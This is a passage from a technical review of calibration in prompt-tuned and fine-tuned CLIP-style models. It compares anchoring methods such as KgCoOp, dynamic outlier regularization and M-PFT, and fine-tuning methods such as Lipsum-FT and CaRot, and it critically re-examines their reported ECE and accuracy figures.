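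In Yao, Zhang and Xu's 2023 results, the penalty raised CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 67.99% to 73.6%, just below the frozen model's 74.22%, but lowered its accuracy on trained classes from 82.63% to 80.73%. Adding the penalty to CoCoOp and ProGrad also raised new-class accuracy by 3 to 4 points and lowered trained-class accuracy by 2.5 to 4 points.

Yao, Zhang and Xu's CoOp also did much better on new classes than the one Wang, Li and Wei tested, which reached only 61.74%. They trained 4 vectors, starting from the words "a photo of a", while Wang, Li and Wei trained 16. A longer prompt has more freedom to fit the trained classes, which may explain part of the difference. How much any anchor helps depends partly on how badly the prompt does without it.

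### ProGrad and PromptSRC

ProGrad restricts the training steps instead of the embeddings. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, compute two gradients at each step, one from the cross-entropy loss and one from the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities are from the frozen model's. If the two point in broadly the same direction, ProGrad follows the cross-entropy gradient unchanged. If they point in opposing directions, it removes the part of the cross-entropy gradient that would increase the divergence. For example, if the cross-entropy gradient is (3, −1) and the divergence gradient is (0, 2), it uses (3, 0). With 16 images per class it removes only 80% of the opposing part, which here would leave (3, −0.2). ProGrad only limits movement away from the frozen model, whereas adding the divergence to the loss would also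 pull the prompt back towards it. With a ResNet-50 and 16 images per class, ProGrad reached an accuracy of 74.28%, CoOp 73.49%, and CoOp with the divergence added to its loss 73.39% at best. The frozen model's mistakes also limit ProGrad. The frozen model had misclassified many of the images that ProGrad got wrong and CoOp got right.

PromptSRC trains vectors in every layer of both encoders, so it has to anchor the image embeddings as well. In *Self-regulating Prompts*, Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) add three penalties to the cross-entropy loss: the absolute difference between the tuned and frozen image embeddings, the same difference for the text embeddings, and the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. They average the frozen text embeddings over several templates so that the anchor doesn't depend on the wording of one prompt. They also average the learned vectors across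 epochs, with weights that follow a bell curve. They note that stopping training early, which would also keep the prompt close to the frozen model, lowers accuracy on the trained classes. Wang, Li and Wei measured an ECE of 3.75% on trained classes and 4.15% on new ones for PromptSRC, close to the frozen model's 3.58% and 4.61%. Because PromptSRC combines several changes, these figures don't show which one preserves calibration.

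### Underconfidence on the trained classes

KgCoOp's ECE is 4.48% on new classes but 5.82% on trained ones, where it is underconfident. Wang, Li and Wei describe this as a trade-off, because the penalty keeps confidence near the frozen model's level even where training has made the model more accurate.

If this is right, KgCoOp should be worst calibrated where its accuracy rose most. The table lists its accuracy gains on trained classes, from Yao, Zhang and Xu, next to its ECEs on trained classes, from Wang, Li and Wei.

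| Dataset | KgCoOp's accuracy gain over the frozen model (points) | KgCoOp ECE (%) | CoOp ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 29.2 | 10.97 | 1.50 |
| DTD | 24.3 | 8.02 | 6.73 |
| Flowers102 | 22.9 | 10.05 | 2.38 |
| UCF101 | 12.4 | 4.18 | 4.04 |
| SUN397 | 10.9 | 4.69 | 4.57 |
| FGVCAircraft | 9.0 | 5.40 | 5.84 |
| StanfordCars | 8.4 | 11.42 | 2.59 |
| OxfordPets | 3.5 | 2.95 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | 3.4 | 2.65 | 1.38 |
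| Caltech101 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| Food101 | 0.4 | 1.35 | 2.79 |

The two columns agree well, considering that they come from separate training runs with prompts of different lengths. Cars are the exception, with the highest ECE but only a moderate gain. However, Wang, Li and Wei's reliability diagram for cars shows KgCoOp underconfident on the trained classes, as the explanation predicts. Their longer prompt may have improved accuracy on those classes more than the shorter one did.

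Still, KgCoOp raises confidence slightly above the frozen model's. In Wang, Li and Wei's runs, it raised trained-class accuracy from 69.49% to 82.29%. Its average confidence was therefore at least 82.3 − 5.8 = 76.5%, while the frozen model's was at most 69.5 + 3.6 = 73.1%. Confidence rose by at least 3.4 points, but by less than accuracy did.

The trade-off also appears with other methods. Adding KgCoOp's penalty to MaPLe lowered new-class ECE from 5.46% to 4.29% but raised trained-class ECE from 2.75% to 4.01%. In KgCoOp itself, a larger λ improved calibration on new classes but worsened both accuracy and calibration on trained ones.

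### Opposing gradients

To find the source of the problem, Wang, Li and Wei compared the gradients of the cross-entropy loss and the penalty with respect to the learned vectors, using the same optimiser and learning rate throughout. They measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. Most of the cosines were below 0 for KgCoOp, PromptSRC and CoPrompt (another method with a penalty for moving away from the frozen model). Wang, Li and Wei infer that a penalty on the trained classes interferes with the cross-entropy loss, which calibrates those classes well on its own.

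Some opposition is unavoidable, since the cross-entropy loss moves the embeddings away from their frozen positions and the penalty pulls them back. The cosine also doesn't measure how strong each pull is. But in these runs, KgCoOp was only 0.7 points less accurate than CoOp on the trained classes, which suggests that the penalty mostly stopped the loss from raising confidence in answers that were already correct, an increase the trained classes needed.

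They also replaced a growing share of the trained-class names in KgCoOp's penalty, from 10% to all of them, with other words. As the share grew, calibration improved on the trained classes and stayed about the same on the new ones. This is better evidence than the gradients because only the choice of words changed. It also suggests a simple remedy, leaving the trained classes out of the penalty.

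### Dynamic outlier regularization

Dynamic outlier regularization (DOR) anchors words that the classifier doesn't use. Wang, Li and Wei call these words outliers. The method has a preparation stage, which runs once, and a penalty that applies at every training step:

1. Take the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of over 150,000 English words, and remove the names of the trained classes.
2. Put each remaining noun into the prompt "a photo of a [noun]" and compute its average cosine similarity to the trained classes in the frozen model.
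3. Keep the 5,000 nouns with the highest similarity.
4. At each training step, draw a random batch of B nouns from these 5,000.
5. Compute their text embeddings with the learned vectors and with the hand-written prompt, and penalise the difference.

The penalty and the full loss are

DOR penalty = 1 − (1/B) · sum over nouns o in the batch of cos(w_o, frozen w_o)

loss = cross-entropy + λ · DOR penalty

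with λ = 8 for CoOp and 2 for the other methods. Apart from a factor of 2, this is KgCoOp's penalty applied to different words.

For the aircraft dataset, whose trained classes are models such as "737-300" and "A380", the chosen nouns include "airliner", "jetliner" and "military plane". For pets they include "spaniel" and "bulldog". A few are odd, such as "near thing" and "photography" for human actions. If the shared learned vectors leave "airliner" and thousands of similar words where they were, they probably won't move an unseen aircraft model far either. The cross-entropy loss can still move the trained classes, as long as the same vectors can also keep the nouns in place.

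The table gives Wang, Li and Wei's averages over the 11 datasets, before and after adding DOR. The last five methods listed already regularise their training.

| Method | Trained-class ECE (%) | New-class ECE (%) | New-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 → 2.67 | 14.58 → 6.49 | 61.74 → 72.01 |
| DePT | 6.04 → 7.67 | 14.58 → 7.50 | 65.04 → 71.39 |
| CoCoOp | 3.60 → 4.22 | 6.14 → 4.02 | 72.47 → 74.59 |
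| MaPLe | 2.75 → 2.83 | 5.46 → 4.44 | 73.89 → 75.89 |
| CoPrompt | 2.56 → 2.96 | 5.96 → 4.69 | 73.29 → 74.50 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 → 6.07 | 4.48 → 3.99 | 72.21 → 73.14 |
| PromptKD | 4.73 → 4.81 | 4.38 → 3.66 | 79.80 → 80.81 |
| PromptSRC | 3.75 → 3.88 | 4.15 → 3.80 | – |
| TCP | 4.71 → 4.79 | 4.07 → 3.80 | – |

New-class ECE fell for all nine methods. For CoOp, it more than halved but stayed above the frozen model's 4.61%, while trained-class accuracy rose slightly from 82.97% to 83.20%.

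DOR makes the trade-off between trained and new classes much smaller, but Wang, Li and Wei's claim that it breaks the trade-off is too strong, because trained-class ECE rose for every method except CoOp. Most of the increases are a few tenths of a point, but DePT's is 1.6 points. CoOp's trained-class ECE fell on average, but the results were mixed. It fell on five datasets, including scenes (from 4.57% to 0.87%), and rose on six, including flowers (from 2.38% to 4.90%) and cars (from 2.59% to 4.20%). KgCoOp has some of its largest errors on flowers and cars, so DOR may leave CoOp with a milder form of KgCoOp's underconfidence there.

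DOR reduced CoOp's ECE on the new classes from 10.40% to 1.89% on ImageNet and from 15.98% to 2.31% on scenes, but only from 32.12% to 21.21% on aircraft. Wang, Li and Wei plotted the confidences on aircraft and found that with DOR they look like CoOp's on the trained classes and like the frozen model's on the new ones. But the frozen model's ECE on the new aircraft classes is 6.55%, so either the resemblance is loose or CoOp with DOR is still much less accurate than the frozen model on those classes.

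Wang, Li and Wei also compared DOR with an alternative that takes less compute, a temperature fitted for the tuned model on ImageNet and then applied to other datasets. On the new classes, this gave a lower ECE than DOR for KgCoOp (3.36%), PromptSRC (3.48%) and MaPLe (4.05%), but a higher one for CoOp (7.96%) and CoCoOp (4.81%). On the trained classes, it raised the ECE of all five methods to between 6.7% and 9.1%. A user who cares only about new classes could therefore skip DOR in some cases, but a single temperature again can't calibrate both trained and new classes well.

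### Near, far and random words

The choice of words turns out to matter less than the design of DOR suggests. Wang, Li and Wei trained CoOp with nouns from different parts of WordNet:

| Words in the penalty | Trained-class ECE (%) | New-class ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07 | 14.58 |
| Nearest to the trained classes | 2.68 | 7.09 |
| Random | 2.80 | 7.33 |
| Farthest from the trained classes | 2.95 | 7.72 |
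| Names of the new classes (oracle) | 3.13 | 4.34 |

Even the least related nouns cut the new-class ECE almost in half. The nearest nouns did only 0.6 points better, which is about as large as an unexplained difference between the paper's own results. The same method has a new-class ECE of 6.49% in the main results and 7.09% in this comparison. Holding almost any large set of words in place seems to restrict the learned vectors enough to remove most of the damage to calibration.

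The oracle row, from the earlier experiment with the new classes' own names, shows that a perfect choice of words could improve on ordinary DOR by about 2 to 3 points. WordNet might also contain some of the new class names, so ordinary DOR might benefit from that overlap. When Wang, Li and Wei removed all of these names from the pool, CoOp's new-class ECE with DOR was 6.77%, so DOR doesn't depend on the overlap.

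Varying the nouns helps somewhat. With only 10 nouns in the pool, calibration already improved considerably on the new classes but got worse on the trained classes, which Wang, Li and Wei attribute to overfitting to a fixed set of words. Adding more nouns brought little further benefit once the pool was large. Drawing a new batch every 1,000 steps instead of every step raised CoOp's new-class ECE from 6.49% to 7.43%. Replacing WordNet with CLIP's own vocabulary raised it to 8.43%, and replacing it with short sentences from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, raised it to 8.37%.

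Choosing the nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered CoOp's new-class ECE to 4.74%, a bigger improvement than any other design change. But for unit vectors the two measures rank words almost identically, so they should select nearly the same 5,000 nouns. If the embeddings were scaled to unit length for this test, the 1.75-point gap probably reflects variation between training runs. In that case, the smaller differences between word lists are not reliable either.

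### Shifted images and image encoders

DOR also helps under covariate shift, even though it anchors the prompt on words outside the trained classes and the test contains only trained classes. It lowered CoOp's average ECE on the four shifted versions of ImageNet from 7.18% to 4.89%, close to the frozen model's 4.79%. Accuracy rose from 57.72% to 59.73%, 2.5 points above the frozen model. Sample-adaptive logit scaling brought CoOp to nearly the same ECE in Murugesan and colleagues' tests, but it can't change accuracy. For MaPLe, which was less miscalibrated, DOR lowered the average ECE from 5.23% to 4.58%.

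A likely reason is that DOR restricts the learned vectors themselves. They must keep the text features of thousands of other words close to those of the frozen model, so they have less freedom to fit peculiarities of the few training photographs. DOR lowered ECE most where CoOp was most miscalibrated, from 8.40% to 4.97% on sketches and from 15.34% to 11.07% on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, where CoOp was already better calibrated than the frozen model, DOR raised ECE from 0.80% to 1.58%.

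The image-based version of DOR penalises changes in the embeddings of unrelated ImageNet pictures, and it improved visual prompt tuning and CLIP-Adapter on four datasets. Wang, Li and Wei took the pictures from the half of ImageNet's classes most different from those in training. Most of the new-class gain for visual prompt tuning came from the textures dataset, where ECE fell from 13.04% to 8.40%. Average trained-class ECE hardly changed (4.97% to 4.88% for visual prompt tuning and 4.21% to 4.08% for CLIP-Adapter), although it rose for CLIP-Adapter on three of the four datasets. Suitable pictures are harder to find than nouns, so Wang, Li and Wei suggest generating them with a diffusion model.

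### Recovered accuracy and lower confidence

An anchor can improve calibration on new classes by recovering lost accuracy or by lowering inflated confidence. In the standard test, DOR raised CoOp's new-class accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered its ECE by 8.1. The accuracy gain alone could account for the lower ECE, as it could for KgCoOp, and the published averages don't show whether confidence fell.

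On pathology images, DOR reduced CoOp's calibration error mainly by lowering its confidence. ECE on the new tissue types fell from 61.28% to 14.99%, while accuracy rose only from 31.58% to 35.68%. Average confidence fell from an estimated 93% to at most 50.7% (accuracy plus ECE). Anchoring therefore holds confidence down when training would otherwise inflate it, as the text-drift explanation predicts. But the frozen model is more accurate on these tissues, at 44.71%, and has nearly the same ECE, so a user who needs only the new types would do better without the learned prompt.

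DOR's main advantage over corrections made after training is that it also recovers accuracy. Distance-aware calibration brought CoOp's new-class ECE to 7.00%, about as low as DOR did, but it corrected none of CoOp's wrong answers. However, DOR requires retraining the prompt, so it can't repair one that a user received from someone else.

Anchoring also brings back the frozen model's own calibration errors. On new pet breeds, DOR raised CoOp's ECE from 1.57% to 2.94%, close to the frozen model's 3.42%, because CoOp had accidentally corrected some of the frozen model's underconfidence on those breeds. For KgCoOp, the larger problem is underconfidence on the trained classes, for which the user collected labelled images. DOR avoids most of this underconfidence by anchoring different words. A later method loosens the anchor by holding only the average and spread of the text embeddings at their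 frozen values, so the embeddings of individual class names can still move.

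## Controlling the margin between the leading classes

Sharifdeen and colleagues combine this looser anchor with a loss on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is negative when the prediction is wrong. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, margins of 1, 3 and 5 give confidences of about 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99.

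One proposed explanation is that prompt learning makes margins too small on the trained classes, which causes underconfidence, and too large on new classes, which causes overconfidence. This is inferred from a correlation across datasets and prompts: where margins varied more, ECE was lower on trained classes and higher on new ones. But the correlation can't show that training changed the margins, which would take a comparison with the frozen model.

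The reported averages make it unlikely that margins shrank on the trained classes. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so CoOp's average confidence on these classes, with 81.0% accuracy and 6.4% ECE, is at least 74.6%. The frozen model's is at most 73.1%. For MaPLe, the same calculation shows that average confidence rose by more than 5 points. Where these methods are underconfident, it is more likely because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

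CoOp is probably not underconfident on all the trained classes either. On aircraft, its accuracy is 35% and its ECE is 25.7%. If it were underconfident throughout, its average confidence would be about 10%, far below the frozen model's average of at least 24%, so overconfidence is much more plausible.

### Raising the average margin and limiting its variance

The margin loss has two terms:

margin loss = −α · (average margin in the batch) + β · (variance of the margins in the batch)

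with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The first term rewards large margins, and the second penalises margins that differ a lot between images.

Take a batch of four images with margins of 6, 4, 3 and −1. The average is 3. The squared deviations from it are 9, 1, 0 and 16, so the variance is 6.5 and the loss is −0.3 + 0.065 = −0.235. The derivative of the loss with respect to one image's margin is

(1 / batch size) · [−α + 2β · (margin − average margin)]

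| Margin | Deviation from the average | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.025 |
| −1 | −4 | −0.045 |

A negative derivative means training pushes the margin up. The push is 4.5 times as strong on the misclassified image as on the image with the largest margin. The derivative turns positive only for margins more than α / 2β = 5 above the average, so in a batch with an average margin of 3, the loss would push down any margin above 8.

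However, the loss has no target level of confidence. Adding 1 to all four margins leaves the variance unchanged and lowers the loss by 0.1, however large the margins already are. Even doubling the margins lowers the loss, from −0.235 to −0.34. Larger margins can help an underconfident model, but they are risky for an overconfident one.

To choose the weights α and β, Sharifdeen and colleagues tested several values on Caltech101, Food101 and textures. They apparently did this without the second loss described below, since the result for the chosen weights matches their separate test of the margin loss alone. With β at 0.01, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 increased average new-class ECE from 5.66% to 9.50%. Raising β to 0.05 lowered ECE to 8.01% when α was 0.3 but increased it to 6.26% when α was 0.1. The evidence that the variance term protects new classes is therefore mixed.

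Margin-based label smoothing, an older loss that limits large margins on each image separately, lowered CoOp's new-class ECE from 12.45% to 9.66% but raised its trained-class ECE from 6.35% to 9.04%. Both changes are expected from a method that mainly lowers confidence.

### Matching the mean and covariance of the text embeddings

The second loss compares the text embeddings of the trained classes as a group with the frozen ones:

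matching loss = ‖average tuned embedding − average frozen embedding‖² + ‖tuned covariance − frozen covariance‖²

The covariance is a matrix that records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries. The full training loss is

cross-entropy + margin loss + 5 · matching loss

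Matching the mean and covariance restricts the embeddings less than KgCoOp's penalty does. For example, if two class names exchanged embeddings, the mean and covariance would stay the same, so the matching loss would be zero, but KgCoOp would penalise both changes. Sharifdeen and colleagues argue that the looser restriction allows the embeddings of individual class names to be adapted to the task.

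They add the matching loss because the margin loss alone can make overconfidence worse. They argue that when the top class is wrong, enlarging the margin widens that class's lead. For a labelled training image, however, raising a negative margin reduces the wrong class's lead. The argument can still hold for new classes, which have no labels during training. If the shared vectors that separate the trained names also separate the new ones, the leading new class gets further ahead whether or not it is correct.

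The matching loss may help for a different reason than its design suggests. Its first term holds the average embedding in place, and the gradient of that term was typically 17 times as large as that of the covariance term. The loss therefore mostly opposes a uniform shift of the embeddings, and such a shift hardly affects the probabilities. The loss still restricts the learned vectors, which may be enough to improve calibration. Similarly, dynamic outlier regularization removed much of CoOp's miscalibration even when it anchored unrelated nouns.

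### The margin loss alone

Sharifdeen and colleagues tested the parts of their method with MaPLe on the new classes of ten datasets.

| Training loss | New-class ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.15 |
| Cross-entropy + margin loss | 6.15 |
| Cross-entropy + margin loss + absolute distance to the frozen embeddings | 5.17 |
| Cross-entropy + margin loss + matching loss | 4.48 |

(The paper prints 5.09% for the margin loss alone, but its ten separate results average 6.15%. It compares this with 5.76% for cross-entropy, an average that also includes ImageNet.)

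The margin loss by itself made no difference on average. It raised ECE on flowers from 11.67% to 15.76% and lowered it on satellite images from 11.68% to 6.01%. Adding either kind of anchor helped. Matching did better than the absolute distance, but about 70% of its advantage came from textures, where the error was 7.37% with matching and 12.13% with the absolute distance. Without textures, the averages are 4.16% for matching and 4.39% for the absolute distance.

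The table omits matching without the margin loss, so it doesn't show whether the margin loss is needed for new classes. In reliability diagrams, matching alone reduced overconfidence on new classes and slightly reduced underconfidence on trained ones.

With both losses, CoOp's new-class ECE fell from 12.45% to 4.79%, while its accuracy rose only from 68.32% to 69.28%, so most of the drop in ECE must come from lower confidence. KgCoOp and dynamic outlier regularization, by contrast, recovered much of CoOp's lost accuracy.

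On the trained classes, CoOp's ECE fell from 6.35% to 2.93%. More than half of this improvement came from the aircraft dataset, where ECE fell from 25.70% to 4.96%. ECE rose on five of the other ten datasets. KgCoOp, which already has an anchor, improved only slightly, from 6.02% to 5.47% on trained classes and from 3.71% to 3.33% on new ones.

The method also helped two CLIP-style pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet. Average ECE over three tissue datasets fell from 11.12% to 7.09%, and accuracy rose by 1 point. On PanNuke, one of the three, ECE was still 12.40% for PLIP and 16.17% for QuiltNet, which is too high to treat their confidences as reliable probabilities.

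### M-PFT and the angular margin

M-PFT, which Ahamed and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the logit margin with a margin between angles. Muhammad Haris Khan co-wrote both papers, so M-PFT is not an independent test of the earlier idea. It uses two angles:

- θ_jk is the angle between the tuned text embeddings of classes j and k.
- θ_j is the angle between class j's tuned embedding and its frozen one.

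The angular margin is θ_jk − θ_j. If two class names are 40 degrees apart and tuning has moved the first by 10 degrees, the margin is 30 degrees. This calculation doesn't use any images, so a larger angular margin doesn't guarantee a larger logit margin.

Ahamed and colleagues attribute underconfidence on trained classes to collapse, in which the names cluster together and θ_jk shrinks. They attribute overconfidence on new classes to drift, in which names move away from their frozen positions and θ_j grows. The argument about collapse rests on an upper limit for the gap between two logits:

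|logit of j − logit of k| ≤ 2 · s · sin(θ_jk / 2)

As two names come together, the limit falls to zero, and the model can't prefer one strongly over the other.

The inequality is correct, but its limit is far too high to restrict confidence at ordinary distances. For two class names with a cosine similarity of 0.8, it allows a gap of 63 logits, while a gap of 5 already gives a confidence of 0.99. Collapse could keep the gap down to 5 this way only if the names became nearly identical, with a similarity of about 0.999.

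M-PFT adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss:

separation loss = average over classes j of the highest cosine similarity between j and any other class

anchor loss = average over classes j of θ_j²

full loss = cross-entropy + 0.4 · separation loss + 1.4 · anchor loss

The separation loss pushes each name away from its nearest neighbour. The anchor loss is almost the same as KgCoOp's penalty, because for small angles in radians θ² nearly equals the squared distance between two unit vectors. M-PFT amounts to a weaker KgCoOp anchor (a weight of 1.4 instead of 8) plus the separation loss.

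Ahamed and colleagues tested the two terms with MaPLe on ten datasets:

| Training loss | Trained-class ECE (%) | New-class ECE (%) | New-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.29 | 6.18 | 75.64 |
| + separation | 2.49 | 6.80 | 72.06 |
| + anchor | 3.25 | 4.28 | 75.36 |
| + separation and anchor | 2.80 | 4.08 | 76.10 |

The anchor term accounts for nearly all of the improvement on new classes. The separation term alone improves calibration on trained classes but lowers accuracy on new classes by 3.6 points. Using both terms improves calibration on trained classes less than separation alone, but avoids the loss of accuracy on new classes.

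Ahamed and colleagues also report that trained-class ECE rises from 2.80% to 3.12% when they let the anchor's gradient reach the frozen embeddings. It isn't clear why this should matter, since a frozen encoder with a hand-written prompt has nothing for that gradient to update. The difference may come from variation between runs or from an implementation detail.

M-PFT lowered CoOp's average new-class ECE from 12.63% to 4.75% and raised its accuracy from 69.25% to 72.68%. Across nine tuning methods, average ECE fell from 5.98% to 3.86% on new classes and from 4.54% to 3.85% on trained classes. The gains were small for methods that were already well calibrated, and ECE on trained classes rose for ProDA and ProGrad.

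Results were weaker on SigLIP, a CLIP-style model with a different pretraining loss. Average ECE on new classes fell from 4.31% to 3.69%, but the frozen model averaged 3.22% and was also slightly more accurate on those classes.

Both papers chose their loss weights using results on the new classes of three test datasets, then kept the weights fixed for all the others. Most of the results therefore don't depend on new-class labels from the same dataset. But the averages may be slightly too favourable because they include the three datasets used to choose the weights.

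### Do class names collapse or spread apart?

The claim of collapse conflicts with Wang, Li and Wei's claim that cross-entropy training spreads the text embeddings apart. The two claims are unlikely to both be true for the same model and dataset, because they concern almost the same quantity. Text divergence and M-PFT's separation loss both depend on how close names are to their nearest neighbours.

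Wang, Li and Wei have more direct evidence because they compared CoOp's divergence on human actions with the frozen model's. Ahamed and colleagues instead compared angles with ECE across datasets after tuning. They concede that the correlation is weak on trained classes, the ones that supposedly collapse, and cite their ablation as support. But the ablation shows only that pushing trained names apart improves their calibration, not that tuning had brought them together.

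The ablation fits Wang, Li and Wei's explanation quite well. If spreading the names apart raises confidence everywhere, it should improve calibration on trained classes, where MaPLe is underconfident according to Ahamed and colleagues, and worsen it on new classes, where MaPLe is overconfident. The separation loss had both effects, although the drop in accuracy alone could explain the small rise in new-class ECE. Collapse may still occur with other tuning methods or datasets. Measuring nearest-neighbour distances before and after tuning, for each method and dataset, would show whether it does.

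### Images with several labels

*Rethinking BCE Loss for Multi-Label Image Recognition with Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that both movements happen at once. The usual loss for images that can contain several classes, such as a dog and a sofa, is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. According to the paper, tuning with this loss makes the text embeddings of common classes collapse and those of rare and new classes disperse. Tuning methods with higher dispersion tended to preserve each class's original neighbours less well (correlation −0.87).

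The proposed remedy, CCR, penalises differences between the covariance of the model's predictions and the relations between classes in the text embeddings. It resembles Sharifdeen and colleagues' covariance term but acts on predictions. For CoOp, CCR reportedly lowers ECE from 6.92% to 3.67% on trained classes and from 21.58% to 11.03% on new ones.

These numbers need independent confirmation. In 13 of the 14 results for tuned models in the main comparison, new-class ECE is almost exactly three times trained-class ECE, a consistent ratio that separate measurements would hardly ever produce. The frozen model's figures are supposedly averages over six multi-label datasets, but they are identical to those Wang, Li and Wei reported for 11 single-label datasets on all three error measures that the two papers share.

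## Calibration when the whole model is fine-tuned

Full fine-tuning takes far more data and compute than prompt learning or adapters, so researchers usually run it on all of ImageNet instead of 16 images per class. With ViT-B/16, it raises accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 68% to between 81% and 83%. On sketches and other shifted images, accuracy rises much less or falls, and calibration error can triple.

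### Why fine-tuning costs robustness

Standard fine-tuning initializes a linear classifier with the text embeddings of the class names, then trains it and the image encoder together on the cross-entropy loss. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) did this with the photographs in DomainNet, which also contains paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches of the same classes. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% on photographs but fell from about 58% to 55% on the other four kinds of image. More training steps or a higher learning rate widened the gap.

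Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022 called feature distortion. Fine-tuning mainly changes the features of images like those in the training set, while the features of other images change little and fit the new classifier poorly. Their remedy, LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), first trains only a linear classifier on the fixed image features and then trains the whole model. The encoder needs to change less in the second stage because the classifier already works.

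Nam and colleagues tested this explanation on CLIP by measuring how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. It moved the features of shifted images further than those of ordinary photographs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They point out that the theory assumes a linear network and shifted images whose features are orthogonal to the training features, and neither assumption is realistic for CLIP. LP-FT may still help, but probably for a different reason.

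Their own explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the connection between the image encoder and the text encoder. They measure this with an "energy gap":

energy gap = average over images x and texts t of (tuned similarity of x and t − frozen similarity of x and t)²

The texts are 10,000 random strings of eight tokens. Methods with a smaller energy gap kept more of their accuracy on shifted images. But most of these methods work by keeping the model close to the frozen one, which would shrink almost any measure of the distance between them.

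Lipsum-FT uses the same quantity as a training penalty, with new random strings at each step. This resembles dynamic outlier regularization, which holds the embeddings of unrelated nouns in place. It doesn't seem to matter that the strings are meaningless. An older method, CAR-FT, regularizes the model with fixed descriptions of an image's context and reached 43.3% accuracy on infographics. Accuracy rose to 45.8% when random strings replaced the descriptions, and to 46.0% when the penalty also used squared differences.

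FLYP instead keeps the loss from CLIP's pretraining. It turns each class name into a caption, using one of 80 templates, and trains both encoders to match images with captions. WiSE-FT leaves the training alone and averages the weights afterwards:

new weights = (1 − α) · frozen weights + α · tuned weights

### More accurate and worse calibrated

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods after training on ImageNet. The shifted averages in the table cover the usual four test sets and ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions and places. The last row is CaRot, the paper's own method.

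| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE (%) | Shifted ECE (%) | ECE on ImageNet-R (%) | ECE on ImageNet-A (%) | ECE on Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 68.33 | 58.39 | 5.70 | 7.36 | 5.41 | 9.67 | 8.50 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.53 | 57.50 | 8.84 | 21.86 | 11.64 | 30.00 | 25.44 |
| LP-FT | 82.47 | 59.92 | 5.05 | 14.68 | 6.13 | 20.51 | 16.59 |
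| FLYP | 82.69 | 59.40 | 6.35 | 18.36 | 9.67 | 24.35 | 22.00 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.30 | 61.04 | 3.84 | 9.14 | 4.26 | 12.90 | 10.23 |
| CaRot | 83.13 | 62.55 | 4.70 | 7.91 | 5.75 | 12.40 | 6.99 |

On shifted images, LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT are all more accurate than the frozen model, but they also have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). FLYP raises accuracy by 1 point and ECE by 11 points.

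Lost accuracy explains very little of the rise in calibration error on shifted images. Standard fine-tuning lowers accuracy on these images by only 0.9 points relative to the frozen model, but it raises ECE by 14.5 points. If the tuned model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on these images is about 79%, while the frozen model's is at most 66%. The tuned model would then be nearly as confident on shifted images as its 82% accuracy on ordinary images justifies.

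Nam and colleagues found the same ranking with lower calibration errors. Average ECE on the four usual shifted sets was 4.6% for the frozen model, 13.4% for standard fine-tuning and 6.4% for Lipsum-FT. On the four shifted parts of DomainNet, the figures were 4.4%, 15.8% and 8.1%. Lipsum-FT did, however, have a lower ECE than the frozen model on ordinary ImageNet images and on ImageNet-R.

The two studies report different ECEs for the frozen model on ImageNet, 1.9% and 5.7%, although its accuracy is almost the same in both. Wang, Li and Wei report 1.86%, which matches the lower figure. Since the predictions must be nearly identical, the difference probably comes from the logit scale or how the studies compute ECE. The ranking within each study is more reliable than any comparison between them, and CaRot might look worse next to a frozen model with an ECE as low as Nam and colleagues measured.

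### Averaging weights and fitting a temperature

Oh and colleagues also applied two corrections after training, WiSE-FT and temperature scaling. They used ordinary ImageNet images both to choose the WiSE-FT α with the lowest ECE and to fit the temperature.

| Model | Shifted accuracy (%), before and after weight averaging | Shifted ECE (%), no correction | With weight averaging | With temperature scaling |
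|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.50 → 62.36 | 21.86 | 12.09 | 12.59 |
| LP-FT | 59.92 → 61.63 | 14.68 | 13.95 | 9.79 |
| FLYP | 59.40 → 63.42 | 18.36 | 15.30 | 12.17 |
| Lipsum-FT | – | 9.14 | – | 9.98 |
| CaRot | 62.55 → 63.81 | 7.91 | 7.91 | 9.31 |

(The paper's temperature-scaling results for the frozen model are identical to FLYP's, presumably through a copying error.)

Weight averaging takes little compute, and with standard fine-tuning it raises accuracy by almost 5 points and cuts calibration error by nearly half. FLYP with weight averaging is more accurate on shifted images than CaRot without it, but its ECE is about twice as high.

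Temperature scaling removed a third or more of the ECE under distribution shift for the first three methods, whereas on new classes a temperature fitted on trained classes often made calibration worse. Those three models were probably overconfident on ordinary images too, so the fitted temperature lowered their confidence on both ordinary and shifted images.

Temperature scaling raised the shifted ECE for CaRot and Lipsum-FT. CaRot's ECE rose from 12.40% to 15.20% on ImageNet-A but fell from 5.75% to 4.37% on ImageNet-R. A general rise in confidence would have this effect, which suggests that CaRot was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images and that the fitted temperature was below 1.

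### The bound behind CaRot

CaRot comes from a theorem that limits the error on shifted images using only quantities from the training domain:

error on shifted images ≤ error on training-domain images + d / σ_min + Δ + sampling term

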